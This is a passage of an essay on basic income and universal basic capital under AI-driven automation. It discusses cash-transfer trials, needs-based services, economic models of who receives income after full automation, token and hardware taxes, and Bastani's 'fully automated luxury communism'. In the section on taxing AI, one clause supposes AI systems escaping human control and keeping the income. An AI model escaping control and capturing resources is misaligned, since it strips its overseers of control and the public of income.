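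A government could keep investors from leaving by taxing wages instead of profits. If workers receive 60 per cent of national income, a 50 per cent tax on wages pays for grants worth 30 per cent of national income. If automation cuts the labour share to 20 per cent, the same tax pays for only 10 per cent, and under full automation it would raise nothing. Wright's objection therefore becomes more serious as machines replace workers, because the grant has to come from profits, which owners can move most easily.

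Van der Veen has since moved somewhat closer to Wright's position. Van der Veen and Groot (2024) acknowledge in *Revisiting the capitalist road to communism* that welfare capitalism has become more unequal and less hospitable to basic income. Their model separates capital that makes workers more productive from capital that replaces them, and raises the basic income as technology saves labour. In the baseline simulation, a capitalist transition is economically feasible. They add market-socialist reforms to make it politically viable "to some extent", and the outcome depends on who has power over technology. In the most promising version, the productivity of labour and of automation capital grow at similar rates, and the transition gets close to communism before work disappears.

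Those reforms resemble Wright's mixed road and carry a similar political risk. Van Parijs writes that the case for basic income is "emphatically not" based on the claim that "the robots are coming".

### Fairness to the people who work

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster objected to basic income on the grounds that "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of others" (quoted in *Who Exploits Who*, 2024). He also thought most workers would agree, which makes the objection a political obstacle even for people who reject it. Some socialists share his view. Howard (2013), in *Why Marxists and Socialists Should Favor Basic Income*, cites the philosopher David Schweickart, who holds that people who consume have a moral duty to give something back.

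Either side can cite Marx's slogan, since "from each according to his ability" can be read as a duty to contribute or as a prediction of what free people will do. Kandiyali, in *Marx, Communism, and Basic Income*, favours the second reading, because a society that made people work for their share would still follow the old rule of reward for contribution. On this reading, someone who lives on a grant without working breaks no communist principle, though the system fails if too many people do it.

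Van Parijs gave his own answer in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991) and *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He imagines an island with ten fields and two people, Crazy and Lazy. Nobody made the fields, so each person gets five. Crazy wants to farm all ten, so he rents Lazy's five for five sacks of grain a year. Lazy can now live without working, but he is living off his own share of the land, and Crazy agreed to the rent.

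Critics reply that Lazy has no use for the land and profits only because Crazy wants it. The philosopher Gijs van Donselaar's definition of exploitation fits this case: one person is better off, and the other worse off, than either would be if the other did not exist. If each were alone, Crazy would farm all ten fields and pay no rent, and Lazy would have no grain. *Who Exploits Who* responds that such examples depend on particular assumptions about what people want, and that work requirements can themselves cause exploitation. Suppose Lazy would happily live on wild fruit from his five fields, but the law gives land only to people who farm it. He then has to work for Crazy to eat, so he is worse off than he would be alone, and Crazy is better off.

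Van Parijs's argument is convincing for land, but taxing land and other natural resources would not fund a grant people could live on. He therefore treats good jobs as assets too. If a job pays 40,000 and someone equally able would do it for 30,000, its holder receives a rent of 10,000 that the government may tax. Howard thinks any substantial basic income would need such a tax. But an 80 per cent tax on all earnings would also take most of the extra pay people get for working longer or harder, so this reply justifies a moderate grant better than one that takes nearly all output.

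Automation changes the argument because less and less of the output comes from anyone's labour. Under full automation, grant recipients would not be living off other people's work, so there would be no workers to make Elster's complaint. The years before that could be more difficult. If ten people in a hundred still had to work, in jobs such as nursing or rep ​air, they would be supporting ninety others who could easily outvote them on taxes. *Post-Work Socialism* (Gourevitch, 2022) describes an older socialist ideal in which everyone does a share of the necessary work. With ten jobs for a hundred people, each person might work for four years out of forty, but few people can become good nurses in that time.

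Kandiyali thinks a basic income would help people live and work as they like, which is one of Marx's accounts of communism, but would do much less for the other, in which people fulfil themselves through work. Howard replies that workers who can refuse bad jobs can press employers to improve them. This is plausible as long as employers still need workers.

### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to every resident, including children, from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000. In 2025 it was $1,000, about a twentieth of the official poverty line for one person in the state.

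Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the effect of Alaska's dividend on jobs in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska after the dividend began in 1982 with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before then. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent.

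Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that Alaskans spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. Jobs held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, which fits this explanation. If so, the result may depend on the dividends being funded by oil, since taxing residents to fund a grant would also reduce their spending in local shops. Alaska had also abolished its income tax in 1980, which gave people another reason to work.

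### Three trials of monthly payments

Some permanent payments are larger than Alaska's. Since the 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has paid all its members a share of its casino revenue, about $4,000 a year each in the early years. Randall Akee and colleagues found in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010) that the money did not lead parents to leave work. Researchers have also tested monthly payments in temporary trials.

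| | Monthly payment | Who received it | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €560 | 2,000 unemployed people | 2 years | About 6 more days of work in the second year |
| United States | $1,000 | 1,000 people on low incomes | 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week |
| Germany | €1,200 | 122 people living alone | 3 years | No clear change from about 40 hours a week |

For its 2017 basic income trial, the Finnish government randomly chose 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving basic unemployment benefit. The grant was about the same size as the benefit, but recipients did not have to look for work and kept the money if they found a job, so the trial mainly tested the effect of removing conditions. Jouko Verho and colleagues found in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022) that the grant made taking a full-time job much more financially rewarding, yet employment hardly changed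 in the first year. Recipients worked six more days than the comparison group in the second year, but this result is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people at the same time. In a survey, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, but fewer than a third of either group answered.

The best evidence on giving people additional money comes from the American trial run by the non-profit OpenResearch. From late 2020, 1,000 randomly chosen people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, and 2,000 others received $50. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 per cent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), by Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, found that it lowered the share of recipients in the labour market by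 2 percentage points and their yearly earnings by about $1,500, an eighth of the grant. Recipients and their partners cut their working hours by similar amounts. A later version puts the fall in participation at 3.9 points and in earnings at about $2,000. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the paper found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen and the research institute DIW Berlin paid 122 people aged 21 to 40 with low or middling incomes between June 2021 and May 2024. In 2025 the researchers reported that the recipients still worked about 40 hours a week, like the much larger comparison group, and had become more satisfied with their lives. The trial was too small to prove that a basic income does not make people work less, although supporters took it as proof. If weekly hours typically differ from the average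 by about ten, chance alone could move the average of 122 people by nearly two hours. The German result is therefore compatible with a reduction in hours as large as the American one.

Together, the trials suggest that modest payments lasting a few years are unlikely to cause a mass withdrawal from work. They also suggest that people value free time enough to give up some earnings for more of it, which van der Veen and Van Parijs would have welcomed.

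### Why the trials say little about full automation

Trials may understate how much a permanent basic income would reduce work, because people who know the payments will stop have good reason to keep their jobs. Three years at $1,000 a month comes to $36,000, or $900 a year over a 40-year working life, while a permanent grant would pay $12,000 a year. Some people may instead take time off to study or look after a baby while the money lasts, so the trials could also overstate the effect. The Alaskan dividend and the Cherokee payments that Akee studied are permanent, but too small to live on.

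None of the recipients paid the taxes that a national grant would require. Giving $12,000 a year to each of about 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, roughly three-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. The net cost would be lower because many people would pay back in tax what they received. But they would also keep less of each additional dollar they earned, which is why output falls in the earlier table of tax rates.

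A thousand recipients across two states are too few to change what employers pay cleaners. The main mechanism of the 1986 proposal, in which firms automate bad jobs because nobody has to take them, works only if nearly every worker has the grant. A small trial also cannot show how much of a national grant would go to landlords through higher rents.

Under full automation, hours worked would no longer affect output. It would matter much more whether people could live well without jobs and whether the payments would last. The trials offer little evidence about living well without jobs, because recipients could return to work and lived among people who worked.

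Alaska is more informative on the second question. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which came to $1,022 per person instead of about $2,050. Nearly every voter lost money, yet the cut stood, and the state's supreme court upheld it the following year. Wright argued in *Basic Income as a Socialist Project* that a generous grant would strengthen workers, partly by serving as an inexhaustible strike fund. (He set aside his earlier worry by assuming that investors would stay.) But a strike works by withholding labour that somebody needs. If machines did all the work, people could defend their grant only by voting, protesting or going to court.

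*Universal basic capital* would instead give each person a right to a share of capital income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that payments would grow with the capital stock, so the government would not have to keep adjusting them. A legislature might still change the rules, though taking away a property right is usually harder than passing a smaller budget.

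### Equal cash and unequal needs

Suppose everyone in a town receives 1,500 a month, which is just enough for an ordinary life. Dina uses a powered wheelchair and needs two hours of help a day with washing and dressing. The care costs 1,200 a month and the upkeep of the chair 100, so she needs 2,800. The payment meets all her neighbour's needs but leaves Dina 1,300 short, so she has to give up either care or basics such as rent.

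The town could cover Dina's needs by raising everyone's grant by 1,300 a month. If 100 of its 10,000 people are in her position, this would cost 13 million a month, and 99 per cent of the money would go to people who did not need it. Paying the increase only to those 100 would cost 130,000. No realistic growth in output would make it sensible to pay everyone the increase, so a basic income cannot satisfy the needs principle on its own.

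A trade-union critique published by Social Europe makes a similar point, contrasting equal payments with social insurance that gives to each according to need. Its claim that equal payments leave inequality unchanged goes too far. If one person has an income of 1,000 and another 10,000, giving each 1,000 reduces the ratio from 10 to 5.5, even before tax.

Van der Veen and Van Parijs had allowed for cases like Dina's by letting the grant vary with age and degree of disability. Van Parijs later proposed a rule for how large the supplement should be, called "undominated diversity", which *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) discusses. Under this rule, Dina's supplement is too small if everyone in the society would prefer her neighbour's combination of abilities and money to hers. It can stop rising once at least one person who understands both lives, judging by their own idea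 of a good one, no longer prefers the neighbour's. This avoids imposing an official view of the good life, but it sets a low standard, because one person who cares little about moving around could end the increases for everyone who uses a wheelchair.

Any supplement also requires the officials that a basic income was supposed to make unnecessary. Britain's Personal Independence Payment gives disabled people up to £187.45 a week at 2025–26 rates, whatever their income, and they can spend it as they wish. Assessors award points for what each claimant cannot do, and they are often wrong, since claimants have won roughly two-thirds of the appeals that reached a hearing.

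Free services deal better with needs that vary widely. Suppose half of the town's 100 disabled people need 600 worth of care a month and the other half need 2,000. A flat supplement of 1,300 gives each person in the first group 700 too much and leaves each person in the second 700 short. A care service with the same budget of 130,000 could send each person the hours they need. It could also train carers in a town where nobody sells care, or keep going when the price of care rises. The economist Barbara Bergmann wanted governments to complete the welfare state before introducing a basic income because the welfare state "guarantees that certain specific human needs will be met", as quoted by Frase.

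The case for giving Dina cash is that she knows her own life. She may want to pay her sister to care for her, or to get up at six when the care service can't come until nine. In *Guaranteed Income as a Replacement for the Welfare State* (2013), the American writer Charles Murray goes much further and proposes giving each adult $10,000 a year and abolishing the welfare state. He believes families and neighbours would take back responsibilities that officials had taken from them. Some probably would, but Dina needs about 60 hours of help every month for life, and a person with the same needs and no family nearby would have to find neighbours willing to provide it.

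Medical care is even harder to provide through cash payments, because people cannot predict what they will need. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients spent only about $20 a month more on it. Sarah Miller and colleagues found in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that stress and food security improved at first but the gains soon faded, and that physical health did not improve. A grant of $1,000 a month could not pay for a $100,000 operation, but a free health service can spend that much on the few patients who need it.

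Van Parijs accepts much of this. In *Unjust inequalities* (2021), he sees "decisive arguments" for providing a significant part of the basic income in kind, as health care, lifelong education and pleasant public spaces. Van der Veen's model also counted free services alongside cash grants. Cash seems best for needs that vary little between people, such as food and clothing, while services seem best for needs that are large, uneven or hard to foresee. Dina could then buy groceries without an assessment, though she would still need one for her care.

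## Economic models of full automation: who receives the income

A government has to pay for Dina's carer or monthly payment out of somebody's income. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to three groups: owners of robots and data centres, owners of AI companies, and landowners. A tax on the wrong group would raise little, so economists have built models to work out which of these groups would gain most.

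In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka compare the main policies within one such model. They start from a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output for any combination of inputs.

### Hardware and instructions

In this model, hardware acts and cognitive work tells it what to do. Hardware, *K*, includes lorries, robots and the chips that run AI. Cognitive work, *S*, can come from people, *H*, or from AI. A lorry delivers nothing without a driver, and a driver can't deliver much without a lorry, so when one input is scarce, adding more of the other achieves less and less. With invented numbers, one version of the formula is

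1/*Y* = 0.4/*K* + 0.6/*S*,

where *Y* is output. If *K* and *S* are both 100, so is *Y*. If each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, hardware owners receive 40 and the suppliers of cognitive work receive 60.

Growiec and colleagues then consider three ways in which people and AI might combine:

- AI is only a tool, so it is useful only alongside people, and 1/*S* = 0.9/*H* + 0.1/*AI*.
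- AI can do some cognitive tasks alone, here half of them, but only people can do the rest, and the economy needs both kinds.
- AI can do everything, so *S* = 0.9*H* + 0.1*AI*, and nine units of AI can replace any worker.

Each row below starts with 100 workers and 100 units of AI. AI then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. Investors build enough hardware to keep up with the cognitive work, except in the last row, where hardware only triples.

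| | Output | Total wages | Labour share | AI owners' share | Hardware owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 54 | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| AI as a tool | 111 | 67 | 60% | under 0.1% | 40% |
| Partial automation | 330 | 182 | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| Full automation | 1,090 | 54 | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Full automation, little hardware | 531 | 13 | 2% | 27% | 71% |

When AI is only a tool, increasing the amount of it a hundredfold raises output by 11 per cent, because the number of people who can use it stays the same. AI becomes so plentiful that its owners earn almost nothing from it, and workers gain.

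### How scarce tasks keep wages high

Workers gain most under partial automation. At the start, about 56 of the 100 workers do tasks that only people can do. Once AI can handle the other tasks cheaply, all 100 move to the human ones, where they supply 180 units of work. AI supplies 2,000 units of the other kind, but total cognitive work, *S*, reaches only 330, because 1/*S* = 0.5/180 + 0.5/2,000. Output can now hardly grow unless someone does more of the human tasks, so employers compete for the people who can do them, and average pay more than triples.

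The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did in Mozart's day, but musicians' pay has risen because they would otherwise have left for industries where productivity was growing.

The labour share can fall before the bottleneck pushes it up again. If the amount of AI in the example rises only tenfold, the labour share drops from 54 to 32 per cent, but total wages still rise slightly, to 60. A government that looked only at the labour share at that point might wrongly conclude that total wages were falling.

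The model also assumes that people can change jobs easily. An accountant whose work AI can do may not be able to become a surgeon, and the handloom weavers stayed in a declining trade for decades. Growiec and colleagues expect pay to rise for people whose tasks are essential and hard to automate, while people whose jobs a machine can do completely will earn only what the machine costs. Average pay could triple while many people earned less.

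The bottleneck disappears when AI can do the last tasks that needed humans. In the table, going from partial to full automation with the same amount of AI more than triples output but cuts total wages by 70 per cent. Wages may be highest just before full automation, so high wages are not a sign that it is far off.

### When hardware runs short

Growiec and colleagues conclude that the capital share tends towards 100 per cent under full automation. By capital they mean hardware, and they count the income of AI companies separately. A company can copy software onto every suitable machine almost immediately, but chips and robots take time to build, so hardware becomes the bottleneck. In the last row of the table, even infinitely capable AI could not raise output above 750 without more hardware, and the hardware owners' share would approach 100 per cent as output approached that limit.

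This result requires AI's cognitive output to keep growing faster than hardware, which contradicts the paper's other assumption that hardware, cognitive work and output all grow at the same rate in the long run. If they do grow at the same rate, the formula gives hardware owners a constant share. In the example they would keep 40 per cent, as in the fourth row, and AI owners would get nearly all the rest. The labour share falls towards zero under either assumption, so the capital share tends to 100 per cent if AI companies are counted as capital, as they usually are. It is less certain how that income would be divided between hardware owners and AI owners.

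Wages also depend on the amount of hardware. If hardware grows fast enough to carry out all the instructions, total wages stay at 54 while everyone else's income rises sharply. If it doesn't, wages fall to 13, because an additional worker adds little when the machines already have more instructions than they can carry out.

### Why other models reach different results

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task people can. They divide jobs into very small tasks and assume that machines learn the simplest ones first. Their formula gives the following results for one worker with ten machines, each as productive as the worker at any task it can do.

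| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

At first the worker gains by concentrating on fewer tasks. Once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, so few are left that it is worth having the worker do some of the machines' tasks too. The wage then falls to the income from one machine, which is also what the worker would earn with no machines.

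Having more machines postpones the fall in wages. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, the wage is about 1.2 with ten machines and 31 with 100. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which eventually lowers wages, and investment, which raises them. If human work has no maximum complexity and enough very difficult tasks remain, wages can rise for ever. If there is a maximum, wages collapse when machines reach it, which takes 20 years in one of their scenarios and five in another. In a fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of hard ones, so wages collapse and then recover as investment catches up. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the scenarios. Nobody has measured that distribution, so we cannot use the model to predict which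 scenario will occur.

Korinek and Suh suggest that a society might also choose to limit automation, for example by keeping human priests and judges even if machines could do their work. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replace any worker and that computing power will grow without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live entertainment, which need not. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work stays entirely human. No job can pay more than the value of the computing power needed to replace the person doing it. If replacing a singer would take computers that could otherwise produce 40,000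 worth of goods a year, the singer cannot earn more than 40,000 a year, even if the economy becomes a thousand times larger. Labour's share of total income therefore tends to zero as the economy grows, even if wages do not fall to zero.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than before AGI. They could set up a zone without it and produce as they used to, so if the market is efficient, they must earn at least as much outside the zone. As he acknowledges, this holds only if skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs, because farmers in the zone would need land that data centres might outbid them for. The baseline is also low, because "before" in the proof means an economy with no computing power, whereas today's workers already use a great deal of it. In Korinek and Suh's model, the worker also ends up no poorer than with no machines, but only after the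 wage falls by almost four fifths from its peak.

The change may also take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times the capacity of the world's computers.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered scarce land in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019). If the number of machines can grow but the amount of land cannot, landowners collect a growing scarcity rent, and workers can lose even though output rises. But the fixed supply also makes it easier to compensate workers, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. Their result depends on production requiring something that nobody can produce.

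*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, focuses more on how inequality develops among owners. In the past, they argue, saving by the rich limited its own effect on inequality, because additional machines raised wages, as in Allen's account of Britain, and lowered the return on each machine. If robots can run the machines, the return need not fall, and large fortunes can keep growing.

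Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person has everything), and in the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing because the rich save a larger fraction of their income and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. If everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, inequality would settle at some high level. Suppose two families reinvest everything, and one starts with ten times as much as the other. If the richer family earns 12 per cent a year and the other earns 10, the richer one will have about 25 times as much after 50 years.

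They apply the same reasoning to countries, drawing on a later argument by Korinek and Stiglitz. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines for their many underused workers to operate, and they lose that advantage if the machines can run without workers.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the essay runs together several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how much investment returns differ and who really pays a tax. He is right that they need separate answers. The labour share could fall to zero while inequality stayed constant or fell, for instance if small savers could pool their money and earn the same returns as the rich.

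### Reasons to expect slower or smaller effects

Acemoglu bases his forecast that AI will add only about 1 per cent to the economy by 2035 on a simple calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). The gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for 4.6 per cent of tasks and would save an average of 14.4 per cent on them, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent. The effect on output is somewhat larger because firms also invest more.

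The formula is sound for modest changes, but the numbers look out of date. Acemoglu took his estimates of cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, and AI systems can now carry out much longer tasks on their own. If firms used AI for 30 per cent of tasks and saved 30 per cent on each, productivity would rise by 9 per cent, still far below the tenfold increase in the full automation row above. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could bring the largest gains.

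AI's effects could be slow even if the technology is powerful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Where clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want reformers to ask how to make the trials faster, rather than ignore the delay or accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in some fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

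Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. These rejections are better evidence about the models they tested than about a permanent limit, since AI has improved quickly at many things it used to do badly.

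People still have to approve drugs and reorganise hospitals, so the economy counts as partially automated in Growiec and colleagues' model. This delay doesn't change what would happen after full automation. But if it lasted for decades, the people doing the remaining tasks could earn high wages in the meantime, and governments could tax those wages to buy machines.

### Taxing tokens or taxing hardware

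A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that an AI model reads or produces. AI companies commonly charge by the token, so governments could tax the work of machines by taxing tokens. In Growiec and colleagues' model, a token tax works at first but later raises little money. The table continues the example of full automation with little hardware.

| | AI up 100-fold | AI up 1,000-fold |
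|---|---|---|
| Output | 531 | 718 |
| AI owners' income | 142 | 30 |
| Revenue from taxing it at 50% | 71 | 15 |
| Hardware owners' income | 376 | 687 |
| Revenue from taxing it at 50% | 188 | 344 |

If hardware is fixed, a tenfold increase in AI raises output by only a third. The price of AI falls so far that its owners earn about a fifth of what they did, and revenue from a tax on their income falls too. Hardware owners receive the difference. If hardware grew as fast as AI, AI owners would keep well over half of output, and the tax would still raise substantial revenue.

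AI companies might also avoid the fall in price if they have few competitors. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that AI companies collect a lasting fee for their intellectual property, worth about an eighth of output in its main results and up to nearly half in the most extreme case. Growiec and colleagues assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes. The case against taxing AI companies' income is therefore much weaker if a few of them control the best models.

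Wossnig summarises Dave Friedman's objections to a fixed charge per token. Companies decide how to cut text into tokens, so they could use fewer, larger ones and pay less tax for the same work. Friedman also estimates that token prices have been falling about two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 on a million tokens that cost $10 is a 10 per cent tax, but if the price falls to 5 cents, the tax is 20 times the price. If the government instead cuts the tax in line with the price, the tax raises almost nothing per token. A tax on domestic companies also encourages customers to use foreign ones.

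Hardware is easier to count than tokens, but its owners can build the next factory elsewhere. Trammell and Patel show why this problem gets worse when growth is fast. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so he puts all his profits into the other. If he earns 5 per cent a year, he will have twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years, but if he earns 100 per cent, it will take less than a year. Companies now put up with taxes in rich countries partly because they need skilled workers nearby, and robot factories would not need them. Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would have to agree on a global tax on capital, and admit that this would be hard to achieve.

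Some taxes avoid this problem but have others. Land can't move, but all natural resources together earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income. A consumption tax at a constant rate does not discourage saving, and Growiec and colleagues report findings that it could be the main tax while the labour share is still falling. But a rich owner pays little of it as long as he reinvests nearly all his income.

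A country that imports its AI has less to tax. Wossnig simulates a country such as Britain whose companies pay licence fees to AI owners in the United States or China. Corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss those fees, but a tax on the AI companies' local sales, or on the fees as they leave the country, reaches them. Without such a tax, foreign owners reinvest the money and come to own about 70 per cent of the country's capital, and a wealth tax on residents cannot prevent this.

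In the same simulation, if a country owns its AI, a wealth tax cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, even after allowing for avoidance, while an income tax that funds a basic income hardly changes it. This is a good reason to tax wealth if the worry is who controls the machines. But it does not show that basic income fails, since people could have fairly equal incomes after tax while a few still owned nearly everything.

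Official inequality figures might not show that foreigners owned the machines. Growiec and colleagues note that if foreigners receive the income from capital, inequality among residents can fall, because fewer residents are rich. The effect would be the same if AI systems escaped human control and kept the income.

### Does an equal payment reduce inequality?

Growiec and colleagues make the same claim as the trade-union critics of basic income, that an equal payment leaves inequality unchanged, though they set aside how the government pays for it. The claim is correct on one measure, variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If two people have incomes of 20 and 180, the mean is 100, each is 80 away from it, and the variance is 6,400. If both receive another 100, their incomes are 120 and 280 and the mean is 200, but each is still 80 away from it, so the variance is still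 6,400.

But the paper's measure first divides every income by the mean, so that measured inequality does not rise when all incomes grow by the same proportion. On that measure, the two people start at 0.2 and 1.8 and end at 0.6 and 1.4. The payment reduces inequality, measured by the variance, by three quarters, from 0.64 to 0.16. The paper concedes in a footnote that the Gini coefficient would change "slightly", but in this example it halves, from 0.4 to 0.2. A smaller payment would have a smaller effect, but any equal payment reduces inequality relative to the mean.

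However, a government has to fund the payment somehow. If it created the money and output stayed the same, prices would double, and the two people could buy only what 60 and 140 bought before. A 50 per cent tax on both incomes, with the revenue shared equally, would leave them with exactly those amounts. The richer person pays in both cases. The effect of a basic income therefore does depend on who funds it, as the paper argues, but the paper's claim about the payment itself is mistaken.

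### From a tax to equal ownership

To compare a basic income with universal basic capital, consider a fully automated economy of ten people that produces 1,000 a year. One person owns 91 per cent of the machines and receives 910, while the other nine each own 1 per cent and receive 10. The government can provide a basic income by taxing all income at 50 per cent and sharing the revenue equally, or it can provide universal basic capital by putting half of everyone's machines into a common fund in which everyone has an equal share.

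| | Owner's income | Each other person's income |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 910 | 10 |
| Tax and basic income | 505 | 55 |
| Universal basic capital | 505 | 55 |
| Output doubles, basic income stays at 50 | 1,415 | 65 |
| Output doubles, universal basic capital | 1,010 | 110 |

At first, a basic income and universal basic capital have the same effect. A 50 per cent tax halves the gap between incomes, which cuts the variance to a quarter. If output then doubles but the legislature leaves the basic income at 50, a 25 per cent tax is enough to pay for it, and most of the growth goes to the owner. A government could avoid this by tying the payment to total capital income, which universal basic capital does not require, but Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against such a rule, hide their wealth or move it abroad.

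The shares also have to stay equal. If people could sell them, someone with urgent bills might sell to the owner for cash and have nothing to live on later. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to ban selling or accumulating shares. The ban would protect people's income, but Dina could not sell her share to pay for a new wheelchair.

If the common fund holds all the machines, or the tax takes all the income from them, each of the ten people receives an equal income of 100, or 200 after output doubles. Growiec and colleagues call this outcome "fully automated luxury communism", after the title of Aaron Bastani's 2019 book. Dina would still need more than an equal share.

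A 100 per cent tax and a common fund would also leave different people in charge of the machines. With the tax, one person would still own 91 per cent of the machines but earn nothing from them, and so would have no financial reason to replace one that broke. With the fund, all ten people would have an equal claim on the machines, but somebody would have to decide how much of the output to spend on new ones.

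## Fully automated luxury communism and its critics

Aaron Bastani, a British journalist who co-founded the left-wing outlet Novara Media, wanted the state to provide the necessities of life free, much as the NHS provides health care, while technology made them ever cheaper to produce. He did not propose dividing the income from machines into equal shares, although Growiec and colleagues' use of his book's title might suggest that he did.

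### From cheap information to communism

Bastani calls the current wave of technology the Third Disruption, after farming and the industrial revolution. Anyone can copy a digital file at almost no cost, and he thinks other goods are going the same way because more and more of their value lies in information, such as the design of a solar panel or the recipe for growing meat from cells. He expects energy, labour, raw materials and food to become so plentiful that their prices keep falling, and calls this "extreme supply". The sympathetic review *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (dw2, 2019) quotes his comparison of earlier attempts at communism with Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, which Leonardo could imagine but had no way to build.

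Bastani thinks capitalism cannot cope with such plenty because firms need prices high enough to make a profit. Suppose a company spends £10 million developing a program that it can copy for nothing. A million people would pay £15 for it and another million would pay £5. If the company charges £15, it makes a profit of £5 million and half the potential users go without, although supplying them would cost nothing. If it charges £5, everyone gets the program but the company makes no profit. A government could pay the £10 million and give the program to everyone.

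A free-market economist replies in Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that capitalism copes with abundance all the time. Supermarkets make money by selling cheap goods in large quantities, while Google and Facebook charge their users nothing and sell advertising. Online booking put many travel agents out of business, but the market economy continued. This is a good answer to the claim that cheap goods will bring capitalism down. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the million people who go without the program, because advertising can't pay for some goods, such as cancer drugs.

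Bastani's boldest example is mining asteroids. He fears that companies would hold back supply to keep prices up, as the diamond industry did after the South African discoveries. In a passage that UnHerd quotes, he argues that collective ownership would let the price of minerals fall almost to zero. He values the asteroids' minerals at more than $100 billion for every person on Earth, but that figure uses today's prices, and by his own argument such a large supply would make prices collapse. Levy (2019), a socialist critic, adds that the scientist who estimated the value of the iron in one asteroid, 16 Psyche, called the idea of bringing it to Earth "a complete fantasy".

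His programme for the coming years is more modest. Housing, transport, education, health care and information would become free services. Public bodies would stop outsourcing and would buy from local worker-owned firms, which could borrow from new public banks. Publicly owned firms would stay independent of one another and of the government's administrators, so the programme needs no central planner, human or AI.

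Neither Levy nor the Quillette reviewer can see how these reforms would lead to communism, though they disagree about almost everything else. Bastani also leaves it unclear how much plenty his proposal requires. Free homes and buses require only sufficient plenty, yet he promises anyone who wants it a life like that of today's billionaires. Iron from asteroids could not give everyone a private beach, just as robots could not supply the land for Musk's castles.

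### His forecasts in 2026

Bastani began a newspaper article, excerpted in RealClearBooks' *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), with a burger that scientists had grown from animal cells for $325,000. Dale's hostile review from the left, *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?* (2019), collects Bastani's expectations about energy and space.

| What Bastani expected in 2019 | Position in late 2026 |
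|---|---|
| Ever-cheaper solar power | Right so far. Solar's share of the world's electricity rose from under 3% in 2019 to about 7% in 2024 |
| A world beyond fossil fuels by 2040 | Far off. They still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy |
| "Entirely automated" energy saving within a few years | Wrong |
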